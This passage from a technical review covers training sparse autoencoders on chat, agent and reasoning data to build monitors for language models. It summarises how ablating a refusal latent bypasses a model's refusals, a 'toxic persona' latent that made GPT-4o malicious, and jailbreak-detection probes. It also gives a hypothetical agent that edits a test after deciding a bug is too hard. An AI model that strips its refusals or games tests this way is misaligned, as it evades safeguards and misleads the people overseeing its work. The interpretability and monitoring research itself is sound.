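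Markers also change the activations at ordinary words. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in an assistant, a user or a system message. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. In Qwen3.8-27B they did so at all 64 layers, and the difference was as large in the last third of the message as in the first. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models that the researchers edited, later computation got information about the role mainly from the tokens that close the message. The model hadn't necessarily written the "assistant" text, so this effect comes from the label and is separate from the on-policy difference.

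Role labels also affect behaviour. Chen and colleagues planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. When they repeated the claim in a user, tool or memory message, the model explicitly rejected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often, with significant increases in 10 of 12 settings. Each setting had only 30 problems, and some of the effect comes from repeating the claim inside any visible boundary. In the one setting where they separated the effect of the role label from that of the boundary, the label added to the boundary's effect.

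### How much of chat training sits at template tokens

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) looked for what chat training added to Gemma 2 2B. It used a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but learns one dictionary for two models, here the base model and its chat version. Each latent $j$ has a single activation strength $f_j(x)$ and a direction for each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the base direction has almost zero length, the latent looks like a concept that only the chat model represents.

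This can be an artifact of the training loss. The original crosscoder adds the penalty

$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right)$$

A concept might be present in the base model but weaker there than in the chat model. Removing its base direction then lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error, and the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model using other latents, so a shared concept again looks exclusive to the chat model.

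Their test for both artifacts, latent scaling, finds the multiplier $\beta$ that best fits a latent's contribution to a target $y$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\right\|_2^2$$

The test computes $\beta$ for each model and divides the base value by the chat value. When $y$ is the reconstruction error (with the latent's own contribution left in the chat error), a latent truly specific to chat should give a ratio near 0, and a high ratio indicates shrinkage. When $y$ is the reconstruction, a high ratio indicates decoupling. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 "chat-only" latents failed the test.

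Latent scaling only detects the problem. Training the crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, largely fixed it. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents in each batch and doesn't penalise the length of their directions. Most chat-only latents from this crosscoder were genuine. Of these, 40% fired mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activations on those tokens.

Minder and colleagues then ran the chat model with the base model's activations at one layer, except at template tokens, where they kept the chat model's own. Its predictions stayed at least as close to normal as when they used base activations at every token and added the more chat-specific half of the latents. Adding those latents had halved the gap between the models early in a reply. Much of the chat behaviour therefore depends on the template tokens, though a noticeable part doesn't. Gemma 2 2B is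 small, so repeating the experiment on a current model would be useful.

### Keeping each conversation whole

SAE training often follows the pretraining practice of joining documents end to end and cutting the result into blocks of, say, 2,048 tokens. With three conversations of 900, 1,500 and 600 tokens, the first block contains the first conversation and 1,148 tokens of the second. The next block starts with the remaining 352 tokens, without their system prompt or the question they answer, followed by the third conversation. Unless the software prevents attention across the joins, activations in one conversation depend partly on unrelated text from another.

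*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST) instead. FAST applies the chat template to each conversation and runs it through the model by itself, truncating it only if it exceeds 8,192 tokens. It stores the activations in a buffer, shuffles them, trains the SAE on half, replaces that half with new activations, and repeats. Shuffling does no harm because the model has already processed the tokens in order, and the SAE processes each activation separately.

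To explain why joining hurts, they split the gradient (the direction in which a training step moves the SAE's weights) into a clean part and a perturbation from the unrelated text, $g_{\text{joined}} = g_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with the clean part, the variances add, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls:

$$\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{clean}}]\|_2^2}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2} < \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{clean}}]\|_2^2}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}^2}$$

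They checked this by putting 512 unrelated tokens before each conversation. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.28 at the start of training and from 0.37 to 0.20 at step 100. The zero-average assumption favors block training, because if the unrelated text also shifts the average gradient, the SAE learns to fit the wrong activations, and more data won't correct that.

For reconstruction, they compared FAST with block training on web text and on the same conversations, using 5,000 held-out dialogues. They report base-2 logarithms of the squared error. Converted back, their most prominent comparison, a standard SAE at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, looks like this:

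| Training data | Error, all tokens | Error, special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web text in blocks | 4.0 | 36.7 |
| Conversations in blocks | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Whole conversations (FAST) | 2.6 | 1.6 |

FAST's special-token error is about 23 times lower than the web-text SAE's, mostly because FAST trains on conversations instead of web text. Training on whole conversations instead of joined ones lowered the special-token error by another 45% and the overall error by 6%. The gain was larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a JumpReLU SAE, which turns off latents below a learned threshold. The special-token error fell by a factor of 6.5, or about 6 when FAST had the same 2,048-token limit, so longer context explains little of the gain.

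Part of the gain may still come from the first token. A conversation run by itself starts with a marker in the first position, where massive activations are common, while a joined block usually starts mid-conversation. The comparison isolates the effect of keeping conversations whole only if the joined blocks also used the same template.

FAST did not always perform best. At an early layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one FAST SAE had about 25 times the overall error of its web-text counterpart. Li, Ye and colleagues also inserted the reconstructions into the models and measured the change in next-token predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. FAST had the lowest overall divergence in 11 of 12 settings. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where its divergence at special tokens was about 50 times that of the SAE trained on joined conversations, even though its squared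 error there was about 37 times lower. One direction holds 99.9% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, so a better fit to that direction could have lowered the squared error without preserving the predictions.

FAST's latents also seemed easier to interpret. GPT-4o rated 21.1% of them on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as having a clear pattern, compared with 10.2% for training on joined conversations and 7.0% for training on web text, though each rating was based on only five passages. In a separate test on 1,010 instructions, moderately strengthening latents that fire on special tokens improved the answers, but strengthening them a lot made the answers repetitive. This is evidence that the latents influence replies, but it doesn't establish what they represent. Training with FAST took 15% to 21% less time than block training on web text.

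### Rendering the data and scoring the markers

The safest way to render a corpus is to use the production system's code, then compare the resulting token IDs with those of a request the system handled. Comparing only the visible text can miss an inserted system message or a missing beginning-of-sequence token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* notes that earlier work omitted the beginning-of-sequence token by default, although models usually receive it. A transcript that ends with a user's message should still include the markers that open the reply, because the evidence on refusals and tool calls comes from those positions.

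A team should run each conversation through the model separately, with its system prompt and tool schemas. If a public collection lacks them, the team can add the ones it uses in production, but replies written without those instructions may not fit them. When a conversation is too long to fit in memory, cutting off the end at least preserves the remaining tokens' context.

Teams also have to decide what to do about extreme-norm tokens. Dropping the first position works for some models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, dropping it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Teams can instead subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models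 tested.

Removing the direction also made the dictionaries more consistent. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to predictions had no match in a second training run. With the direction removed, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 had a match. Subtracting the direction seems better than dropping every large activation, because a size-based filter might also drop markers that hold a summary of the turn. If a team drops tokens, it should publish the rule and the number dropped, and its monitor shouldn't rely on the SAE at those positions in deployment.

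Marker positions need their own score because they are so few. Suppose they make up 1% of tokens. Overall FVE is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by each group's share of the total variance around the overall mean:

| Variance per marker, relative to other tokens | FVE at markers | FVE elsewhere | Overall FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.794 |
| 100 times | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
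| 100 times | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the SAE loses most of the information at the markers, yet the overall score is only 0.006 below the score for the other tokens. In the last row, the SAE reconstructs the markers nearly perfectly, which raises the overall score even though it reconstructs the words poorly. A report that gave only the overall score would list both SAEs at about 0.8. Separate scores for the markers and the other tokens distinguish them. Measuring KL divergence at the markers would also help catch cases like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the squared error improved but the predictions got worse.

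## Mixing chat data into dictionary training

The first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models, included SAEs for chat models. The team trained these on pretraining documents formatted as if users had typed them, so the data had chat markers but no text written by the model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team got disappointing results with these SAEs and suspected that the SAEs had missed features specific to chat.

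The obvious remedy is to train on conversations as well. The FAST comparison showed that this usually lowers reconstruction error on conversations, but it did not establish how much chat data is enough or whether the resulting latents are more useful for safety work.

### From user prompts to a trained dictionary

The procedure starts with user prompts, which can come from public datasets such as OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote both prompts and answers, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from websites where people tried out chat models. The team discards the recorded replies and has the model under study answer each prompt, which makes the data on-policy. This works fully only for the first message of a conversation, because users wrote their later messages in response to the discarded replies.

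Next, the team collects activations from each conversation as in FAST and shuffles them in a buffer with activations from web documents. Without shuffling, a batch could come almost entirely from one conversation and pull the SAE's weights towards that conversation's topic. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) kept about 30,000 passages of 1,024 tokens in memory and refilled the buffer when it was half empty. Each batch had only 2,048 activations, so few passages contributed more than one.

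It makes sense to set the share of chat data in tokens, because chats and documents differ in length. If a team combines 1,000 documents of 2,000 tokens with 1,000 chats of 500 tokens, chats make up half of the items but provide only 20% of the activations.

*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) describes a small training mix that is half SlimPajama, a general pretraining collection, and half prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, paired with the target model's own replies. Each sample has its own 4,096-token window, and each SAE trains on 500 million tokens. Each batch for the main SAE is half base-model activations and half chat-model activations, so that one dictionary describes both models.

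The last choice is whether to train a new SAE on the mix or to fine-tune one that already reconstructs web text. Fine-tuning takes less compute, and the evidence below suggests it works about as well, with one possible drawback.

### Common concepts get the latents

An SAE tends to use its limited latents for common concepts because its loss is an average over the training data. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how common a concept has to be to get its own latent. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then looked for latents specific to individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt that named it and took the five most active latents. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation was specific to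 the concept.

They compared the results with how often each name occurred in a stand-in for the SAEs' training data. A latent counts as alive if it fires at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had only about 12 million alive latents. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. As a rule of thumb, a concept with frequency $p$ needs about $1/p$ alive latents, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion.

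Changing the mix changes $p$. If a share $\alpha$ of the tokens comes from chats, then

$$p_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,p_{\text{chat}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{web}}$$

Suppose that a certain kind of request occurs once in 100,000 chat tokens but only once in a billion web tokens:

| Chat share of tokens | Frequency in the mix | Alive latents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 5% | 1 in 2 million | 2 million |
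| 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 200,000 |

Raising the chat share of the training data to 5% cuts the required dictionary size by a factor of 500, and raising it from there to 50% cuts the size by another factor of 10. However, concepts found only on the web become rarer as the chat share grows. The loss is negligible at 5%, but at 50% these concepts are half as common and need a dictionary twice as large. A team with a very large dictionary can probably manage with a small share of chats, while a team with a small dictionary needs more.

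This is a rough guide, because Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that a single word names, and the same threshold may not hold for something as diffuse as reluctance to answer. The reconstruction can also preserve a concept that has no dedicated latent. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a monitor based on individual latents is easier to build when the concept has its own. Even the largest of these SAEs had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Sonnet could list them all.

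### Testing the dictionaries on refusals

The clearest experiment on chat data concerns the refusal direction, a single direction in a model's activation space. Researchers find it by taking the average activation at the last token of harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Removing this direction from the model's activations makes the model much less likely to refuse. The direction is therefore a good test case, because researchers know in advance what a dictionary should capture.

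The experimenters trained two SAEs on activations from the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model with 24 layers. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens, with the same settings. The experimenters put both datasets into Qwen's chat template, so the template's presence can't explain the differences in the results.

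On general reconstruction, each SAE did better on the kind of text it had learned from, as one would expect. The experimenters then computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of instructions, and computed it again from each SAE's reconstructions. In the notation of the first section,

$$\hat r = \mathbb{E}[\hat x_{\text{harm}}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat x_{\text{safe}}] = \sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}[f_i(x_{\text{harm}})] - \mathbb{E}[f_i(x_{\text{safe}})]\Big)\,W_{d,i}$$

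The decoder's offset cancels, leaving a sum over latents, each weighted by how much more strongly it fires on harmful instructions. The chat SAE's reconstruction pointed much closer to the true direction than the Pile SAE's and had a smaller relative error, even though the chat SAE had fewer active latents on chats, averaging 57 per token compared with 75.

The chat SAE also needed fewer latents to approximate the true direction. The experimenters ranked each SAE's latents by their weight in the sum, kept the top few and fitted new coefficients to approximate it. One latent from the chat SAE approximated the direction better than 32 from the Pile SAE.

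For steering, they took the latent from each SAE that was closest to the refusal direction and removed its direction $\hat d$ (scaled to length 1) from every activation $x$, at every layer and token:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

In a test on 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat SAE's latent bypassed more refusals than removing the Pile SAE's latent, and slightly more than removing the true refusal direction.

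The two latents also fire in different places. The chat SAE's latent mostly fires on the template markers that follow a harmful request, while the Pile SAE's often fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appear. This fits the frequency argument. Web text contains plenty of violence but few people asking an assistant to help with it, so a dictionary trained on web text should be more likely to learn a latent for violence than one for harmful requests.

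Another SAE was trained only on the instructions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, not the replies. With only 100 million training tokens, it beat the Pile SAE on the direction test and many of the others. That is encouraging for teams with little data, but the test uses activations from the end of the instruction, before any reply exists, so it can't measure what an SAE loses by never training on the assistant's turns. The replies in the full dataset came from other models, so this gain evidently doesn't require on-policy data either.

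The experimenters also trained SAEs on the base model's activations. The one trained on activations from chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model's activations from Pile text, which suggests that the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. These results come from one very small model and one direction. The experiment also compared only unmixed datasets, so it supports adding chats but doesn't show what proportion of chats is best.

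### Recipes from three larger projects

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) changed the approach used in the first release. They trained SAEs and transcoders on pretraining text for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the chat versions, they took prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, generated replies with the corresponding Gemma model, and fine-tuned the pretraining SAEs on the resulting conversations. They say that starting from an existing SAE speeds up training and makes it easier to keep the number of active latents on target. It also lets researchers compare a chat SAE with its pretraining counterpart latent by latent.

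Their evaluation data was less representative than their training data. Unless they noted otherwise, they scored the tools on 1,024-token sequences of pretraining text and left out the special tokens that start and end a sequence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used much less chat data for their activation verbalizers. About 95% of their corpus was pretraining-like text, and the rest came from post-training transcripts of earlier Claude models. They did not try to produce on-policy data, and they describe this omission as standard practice in dictionary learning. *Gemma Scope 2* is an exception.

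They had a reason to avoid chats in the first stage of training, when the verbalizer learns from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. The prompt for these summaries asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage. If the passage was a chat, Opus would be guessing at the thoughts of an assistant like itself, and its assumptions could leak into the verbalizer. They reasoned that ordinary text avoids this problem because it has no assistant. The reinforcement learning stage doesn't need summaries, so the concern doesn't apply there. In that stage, they gave activations from chats a weight of 50% for the open models, but didn't do the same for Claude.

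They also didn't study the effect of this choice carefully, so the verbalizer's successes on Claude's chats are evidence only that 5% can be enough for some purposes. Comparing several mixes would take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma-3-27B alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

The SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* was trained without chat data but was still useful on chats. OpenAI researchers used it to study why GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad advice, such as advice about car maintenance. They compared how strongly each latent fired before and after the fine-tuning, steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents that increased most, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled the behaviour.

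They named the most influential one the "toxic persona" latent. On pretraining documents, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, it fires on jailbreaks and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. Its peak activation separated jailbreaks that give the assistant a transgressive character from benign instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

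This seems to conflict with the refusal experiment, where a dictionary trained on web text did badly. Scale is one likely explanation, because the OpenAI SAE had 64 times as many latents (2.1 million) and trained on 340 times as many tokens (136 billion). The concept also matters. Pretraining text contains many examples of a toxic persona, such as villains speaking in novels and news reports, whereas requests to an assistant appear mostly in chats.

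The success also provides little evidence about what the SAE missed. The researchers searched 2.1 million latents for any that explained the behaviour, and found some. If chat training had created another relevant concept without a counterpart in web text, this search would probably not have found it.

### What chat data didn't fix

Smith and colleagues tested chat fine-tuning on the harder task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt even when a jailbreak disguises it. They trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B's chat model, using 4,046 prompts, and tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The data also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous question.

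A linear probe on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted test set. Probes that used a single SAE latent did much worse. Probes with about 20 latents could fit the training data but generalised less well to the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats that included the model's own replies closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to test whether the information survives at all. On the shifted test set, the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 below the probe on raw activations. With a fine-tuned SAE the gap was 0.039, so fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the loss. If these differences aren't noise, chat data did more to help the SAE gather the concept into fewer latents than to help it preserve the information.

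Retraining the SAE from scratch on chats gave about the same probe results as fine-tuning it. Resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case all of them already represented other concepts, also gave similar results, but seemed to make them harder to interpret. Adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data, in several amounts, made no significant difference. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend taking an SAE trained on pretraining data and fine-tuning it on a modest amount of chat data.

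Their results give little support to the idea that the remaining gap comes from data that still isn't representative enough. They suggest other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or SAEs may represent the relevant concepts poorly regardless of the training corpus. A dictionary could also contain latents for misleading patterns alongside the real ones, with nothing to make a sparse probe select the right ones.

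Their finding is compatible with the success on refusals, because a dictionary can do well on the refusal test and still be a poor basis for a monitor. The refusal experiment tested whether an SAE preserves an average difference between plainly harmful and plainly harmless instructions. Smith and colleagues required a correct verdict on each disguised prompt, including those where the jailbreak stops the model from refusing.

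The SAEs did help the team find flaws in the training data. One of the best latents for telling harmful and harmless prompts apart responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team then cleaned the data, which presumably improved the linear probes too.

### Dictionaries for a single domain

Training a dictionary on one narrow domain might help even more than adding some chat data. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At matched sparsity, their SAEs had an FVE about 15% to 20% higher than Gemma Scope SAEs. Some latents were specific, such as one for infectious mononucleosis. The researchers conclude that the field should move from general dictionaries to specialised ones.

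Their corpus also shows that a narrow dataset can fail to represent its own domain. All but a few hundred of its roughly 195,000 examples are multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical entrance exams, which are nothing like what a worried parent would write about a rash. For a deployed medical assistant, real patients' questions would be a better source, even if there were fewer of them.

Another set of experiments compared ways of specialising an SAE for Gemma 2B, using school and college textbooks with 1 million to 10 million tokens per subject. The first method fine-tuned a general SAE on the subject, and the second trained a small new one on the subject alone. The third kept the general SAE unchanged and trained a small SAE on its errors, so that

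$$\hat x_{\text{total}} = \hat x_{\text{general}} + \hat x_{\text{special}}, \qquad \hat x_{\text{special}} \approx x - \hat x_{\text{general}}$$

Fine-tuning and the small new SAE preserved slightly more of the model's prediction quality. But the fine-tuned latents fired on almost the same text as before and kept the same interpretations, so the better reconstruction came from small adjustments rather than new concepts. The SAE trained on errors found rarer latents, and raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from judged its latents more specific to the subject than those of the small new SAE.

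The *Gemma Scope 2* recipe may have this drawback. A chat SAE fine-tuned from a pretraining SAE could have a better FVE on chats without gaining many latents for things that happen only in chats. The problem may be smaller with chat data, because a chat collection provides far more data than the textbook experiments used. Counting the latents that changed direction during fine-tuning is an easy way to check. Training an extra SAE on the errors avoids the problem and leaves existing latents unchanged, but it requires running two SAEs.

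When a corpus contains only a few concepts and the dictionary is large, the SAE may also specialise too much, splitting one concept into many narrow variants, because a single precise latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than a combination of general ones. A smaller dictionary should reduce this splitting.

### Does a latent belong to the model or to the data?

If the choice of corpus decides which latents appear, some latents may reflect the corpus rather than the model. An SAE might learn a latent for a pattern that is common in the data but that the model never uses as a unit. For example, a corpus full of refusals to chemistry questions might produce a "refusing a chemistry question" latent, even if the model handles refusals and chemistry separately. This is more serious than missing a concept that is absent from the corpus, because in that case the model still has the concept and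 the SAE has only failed to find it. Training the SAE on the model's own pretraining corpus wouldn't prevent these misleading latents, since a concept can be common there without being one the model uses.

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency mattered because of what the SAE learned or because of what the model had learned. In the refusal experiment, both SAEs used the same model but learned different latents, so the SAE's corpus has an effect of its own. O'Neill and colleagues note that SAEs with the same model and data also learn substantially different latents if they start from different random weights.

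One reply is that researchers can test whether the model uses a latent. Removing the chat SAE's refusal latent stopped many refusals, and steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o's answers malicious. An accidental pattern in the data would be unlikely to have such effects. But this evidence covers only the latents that someone has tested, which are a tiny fraction of any dictionary.

Smith and colleagues give a more radical reply, doubting that models have a single set of true concepts for SAEs to find. An approximation may be good enough to debug a strange failure or detect deception. This attitude seems more useful for monitoring, but it limits what we can infer from a dictionary. If a dictionary depends partly on its corpus, the absence of a "deception" latent is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, and the number of latents devoted to a subject doesn't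 measure how important the subject is to the model.

### How many different activations are enough

Generating chat data with the model takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether an SAE can train on the same activations repeatedly. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained 96 SAEs on web text with Llama-3.1 8B. They varied the dictionary size, the total number of training tokens $N$, and the number of distinct activations $U$, so that training ranged from 128 passes over a small buffer to a single pass over fresh data.

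Very small buffers did badly. With 16,000 latents and 128 million training tokens, FVE was 0.58 for 1 million different activations and 0.64 for entirely fresh ones. But the curve soon flattened. For the largest training budget, 1.28 billion tokens, these buffers came within 0.005 of the best FVE:

| Latents | Different activations needed | Reduction in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20–40 million | 32–64 times |
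| 32,000 | 40–80 million | 16–32 times |
| 64,000 | 80–160 million | 8–16 times |
| 128,000 | 160–320 million | 4–8 times |

This works out to roughly 1,200 to 2,400 different activations per latent at every size. The pattern agrees with a prediction by Templeton and colleagues that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the data needed should grow in proportion to the number of latents. It may also help explain why the instruction-only SAE did well on refusals. That SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 100 million tokens, or about 3,050 tokens per latent, which is above the range in the table, though the model and type of SAE were different.

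To describe the value of repetition, Koriagin and colleagues let $R = N/U - 1$ be the number of repeat passes and assume that each pass is worth less than the one before, by a factor that decays as $e^{-r/R^*}$. Adding up the passes gives an effective number of activations:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + \int_0^R e^{-r/R^*}\,dr\right] = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

Repeated data is almost as good as fresh data when $R$ is small compared with $R^*$, but when $R$ is large, the effective number levels off at $U(1+R^*)$ and more passes add nothing. The fitted $R^*$ shrinks by about 30% each time the dictionary doubles in size, so larger dictionaries benefit less from repeated data.

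Each activation in Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each, so storing 640 million activations takes 5.2 terabytes, while storing 40 million takes about 330 gigabytes. The same flattening appeared with mathematical text, at 80 million activations for a 32,000-latent SAE, and with Python code, at 40 million. The experiments didn't include chats. Absorption, one measure of latent quality, got worse with larger buffers for two of the three dictionary sizes tested. It occurs when a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over part of its role.

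Replaying a buffer can't add a concept that the buffer lacks. A concept with frequency $p$ is missing from a buffer of $U$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^U$. Tokens from the same chat are far from independent, so for chat data it is safer to count conversations. A buffer of 40 million activations with a 5% chat share holds 2 million chat tokens, or 2,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens. A kind of request that appears in one conversation in 1,000 would turn up about twice, with about a 13.5% chance of not appearing at all. Replaying the buffer 16 times would repeat the same conversations without adding new examples.

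The problem would barely affect the overall FVE, because chats supply only one token in twenty. A team that mixes in a small share of chats should therefore track FVE on held-out chats and keep adding new conversations until it plateaus, even if the web portion needs no more data.

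## Adding agent runs and very long contexts

A 1,000-token chat is mostly a person's questions and a model's answers. In the 180,000-token coding run from the first section, the developer wrote one request, and most of the other tokens came from files, test logs and error traces. A team that adds such runs to a corpus has to decide which tokens to use and whether it has the resources to process such long contexts at all.

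### What fills an agent run

Suppose the agent wrote 20,000 of the run's 180,000 tokens and read most of the rest in tool results, including a dozen printouts of 5,000 tokens each from the same test suite. Those twelve nearly identical texts make up a third of the run. Their activations differ somewhat because each printout follows different context, but they add much less variety than 60,000 tokens from unrelated documents would.

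Agents also carry out plans over many turns. The agent might conclude at turn 40 that the bug is too hard to fix, then edit the test at turn 150. A 2,048-token window around the edit would leave out that conclusion, so the activations in the window would differ from those in deployment. The team should therefore run the whole transcript through the model and discard surplus activations afterwards. Deleting eleven of the printouts beforehand would change every activation after them.

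The tool's purpose determines which activations are surplus. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how agents' behaviour changes during training. It processes whole transcripts but counts SAE latents only in the agents' output, leaving out system prompts, environment updates and tool responses. This suits the study of behaviour, but an SAE meant to show how a model reacts to a malicious tool result needs activations from when the model reads that result.

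### Three corpora from the same runs

Suppose a company has 1,000 agent runs. In 900 of them, a support agent takes 10 turns and 5,000 tokens. In the other 100, a coding agent takes 200 turns and 180,000 tokens. The team can draw activations uniformly from all tokens, take one from each assistant turn, or take the same number from each run:

| Sampling unit | Share from support runs | Share from coding runs |
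|---|---|---|
| Token | 20% | 80% |
| Turn | 31% | 69% |
| Run | 90% | 10% |

Most latents in an SAE fitted to the token sample would represent code and logs, while most in one fitted to the run sample would represent customer support. The best sampling unit depends on how the tool will be used. Token sampling matches the workload of a monitor that reads every token, turn sampling suits a probe that checks each action before the agent takes it, and run sampling suits a team whose reviewers open one case per flagged run.

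*Beyond the Black Box* splits function-calling runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset into turns, with one row per decision. Each row keeps all the context up to that point, and the paper averages the activations of the last 32 tokens. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) splits by sentence instead, and trains SAEs on 430,122 averaged sentence activations from 12,102 prompts, or about 36 per prompt. A problem that leads to twice as many sentences therefore has twice the influence on training. Averaging also blurs whatever happens at a single token, such as a marker that opens a reply.

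Whatever the unit, activations from one run resemble each other. If a team takes $m$ activations from each of $k$ runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors within a run, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 runs, 2,000 activations from each and a correlation of 0.1 between activations from the same run, the 200,000 activations give about as precise an average as 1,000 independent ones. Taking 20,000 per run would barely increase that effective sample size, while doubling the number of runs would double it. It seems sensible to cap the number of activations per run and collect more runs instead.

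### Dictionaries fitted to tool use and reasoning

Few teams have trained SAEs on agent data. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did so for six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It trained each SAE on about 50 million tokens of web text, then on about 10 million tokens from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to use a tool. It started with web text to reduce the risk that a narrow dataset would leave gaps in the dictionary.

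At the last token before the reply, probes on five or fewer latents usually predicted whether the model would call a tool about as well as probes on the raw activations did. The models called tools too often, and Shi and colleagues used the latents to estimate and cancel this bias. Accuracy on requests that didn't need a tool rose by 4 to 17 percentage points in five of the six models.

This is a better result for sparse probes than Smith and colleagues got on harmful intent, but the test was easier. The probes were trained and tested on examples from the same benchmark, which was also used to select the latents. They also only had to distinguish calling a tool from asking the user for missing information. The experiment shows that the two-stage recipe can work for single decisions, but it isn't evidence about long runs.

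Reasoning traces are easier to collect than agent runs, but their length is also a problem. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trains one SAE on a model's reasoning about mathematics problems and another on answers without reasoning. The reasoning data contains 108 million tokens in sequences of 1,024, which is roughly one sequence for each of the about 103,000 problems in the source dataset. The SAE therefore probably learned little about the later parts of long traces.

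The resulting latents also need checking. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined latents that fire more on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 configurations, 45% to 90% of these candidates also fired when the researchers inserted a few tokens associated with them into text without reasoning. For the rest, the researchers used a language model to help find text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. A "planning" latent from agent runs could similarly be responding to stock phrases that agents use when they plan.

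Work on robots suggests a stricter test for agent SAEs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains SAEs on activations from robots' attempts at tasks and evaluates them both on recorded data and by the robot's behaviour in closed loop, where each action affects what the robot sees next. A similar test for a coding agent could reveal small reconstruction errors that add up over 200 turns, which a score on recorded transcripts would miss.

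### Does length alone hurt reconstruction?

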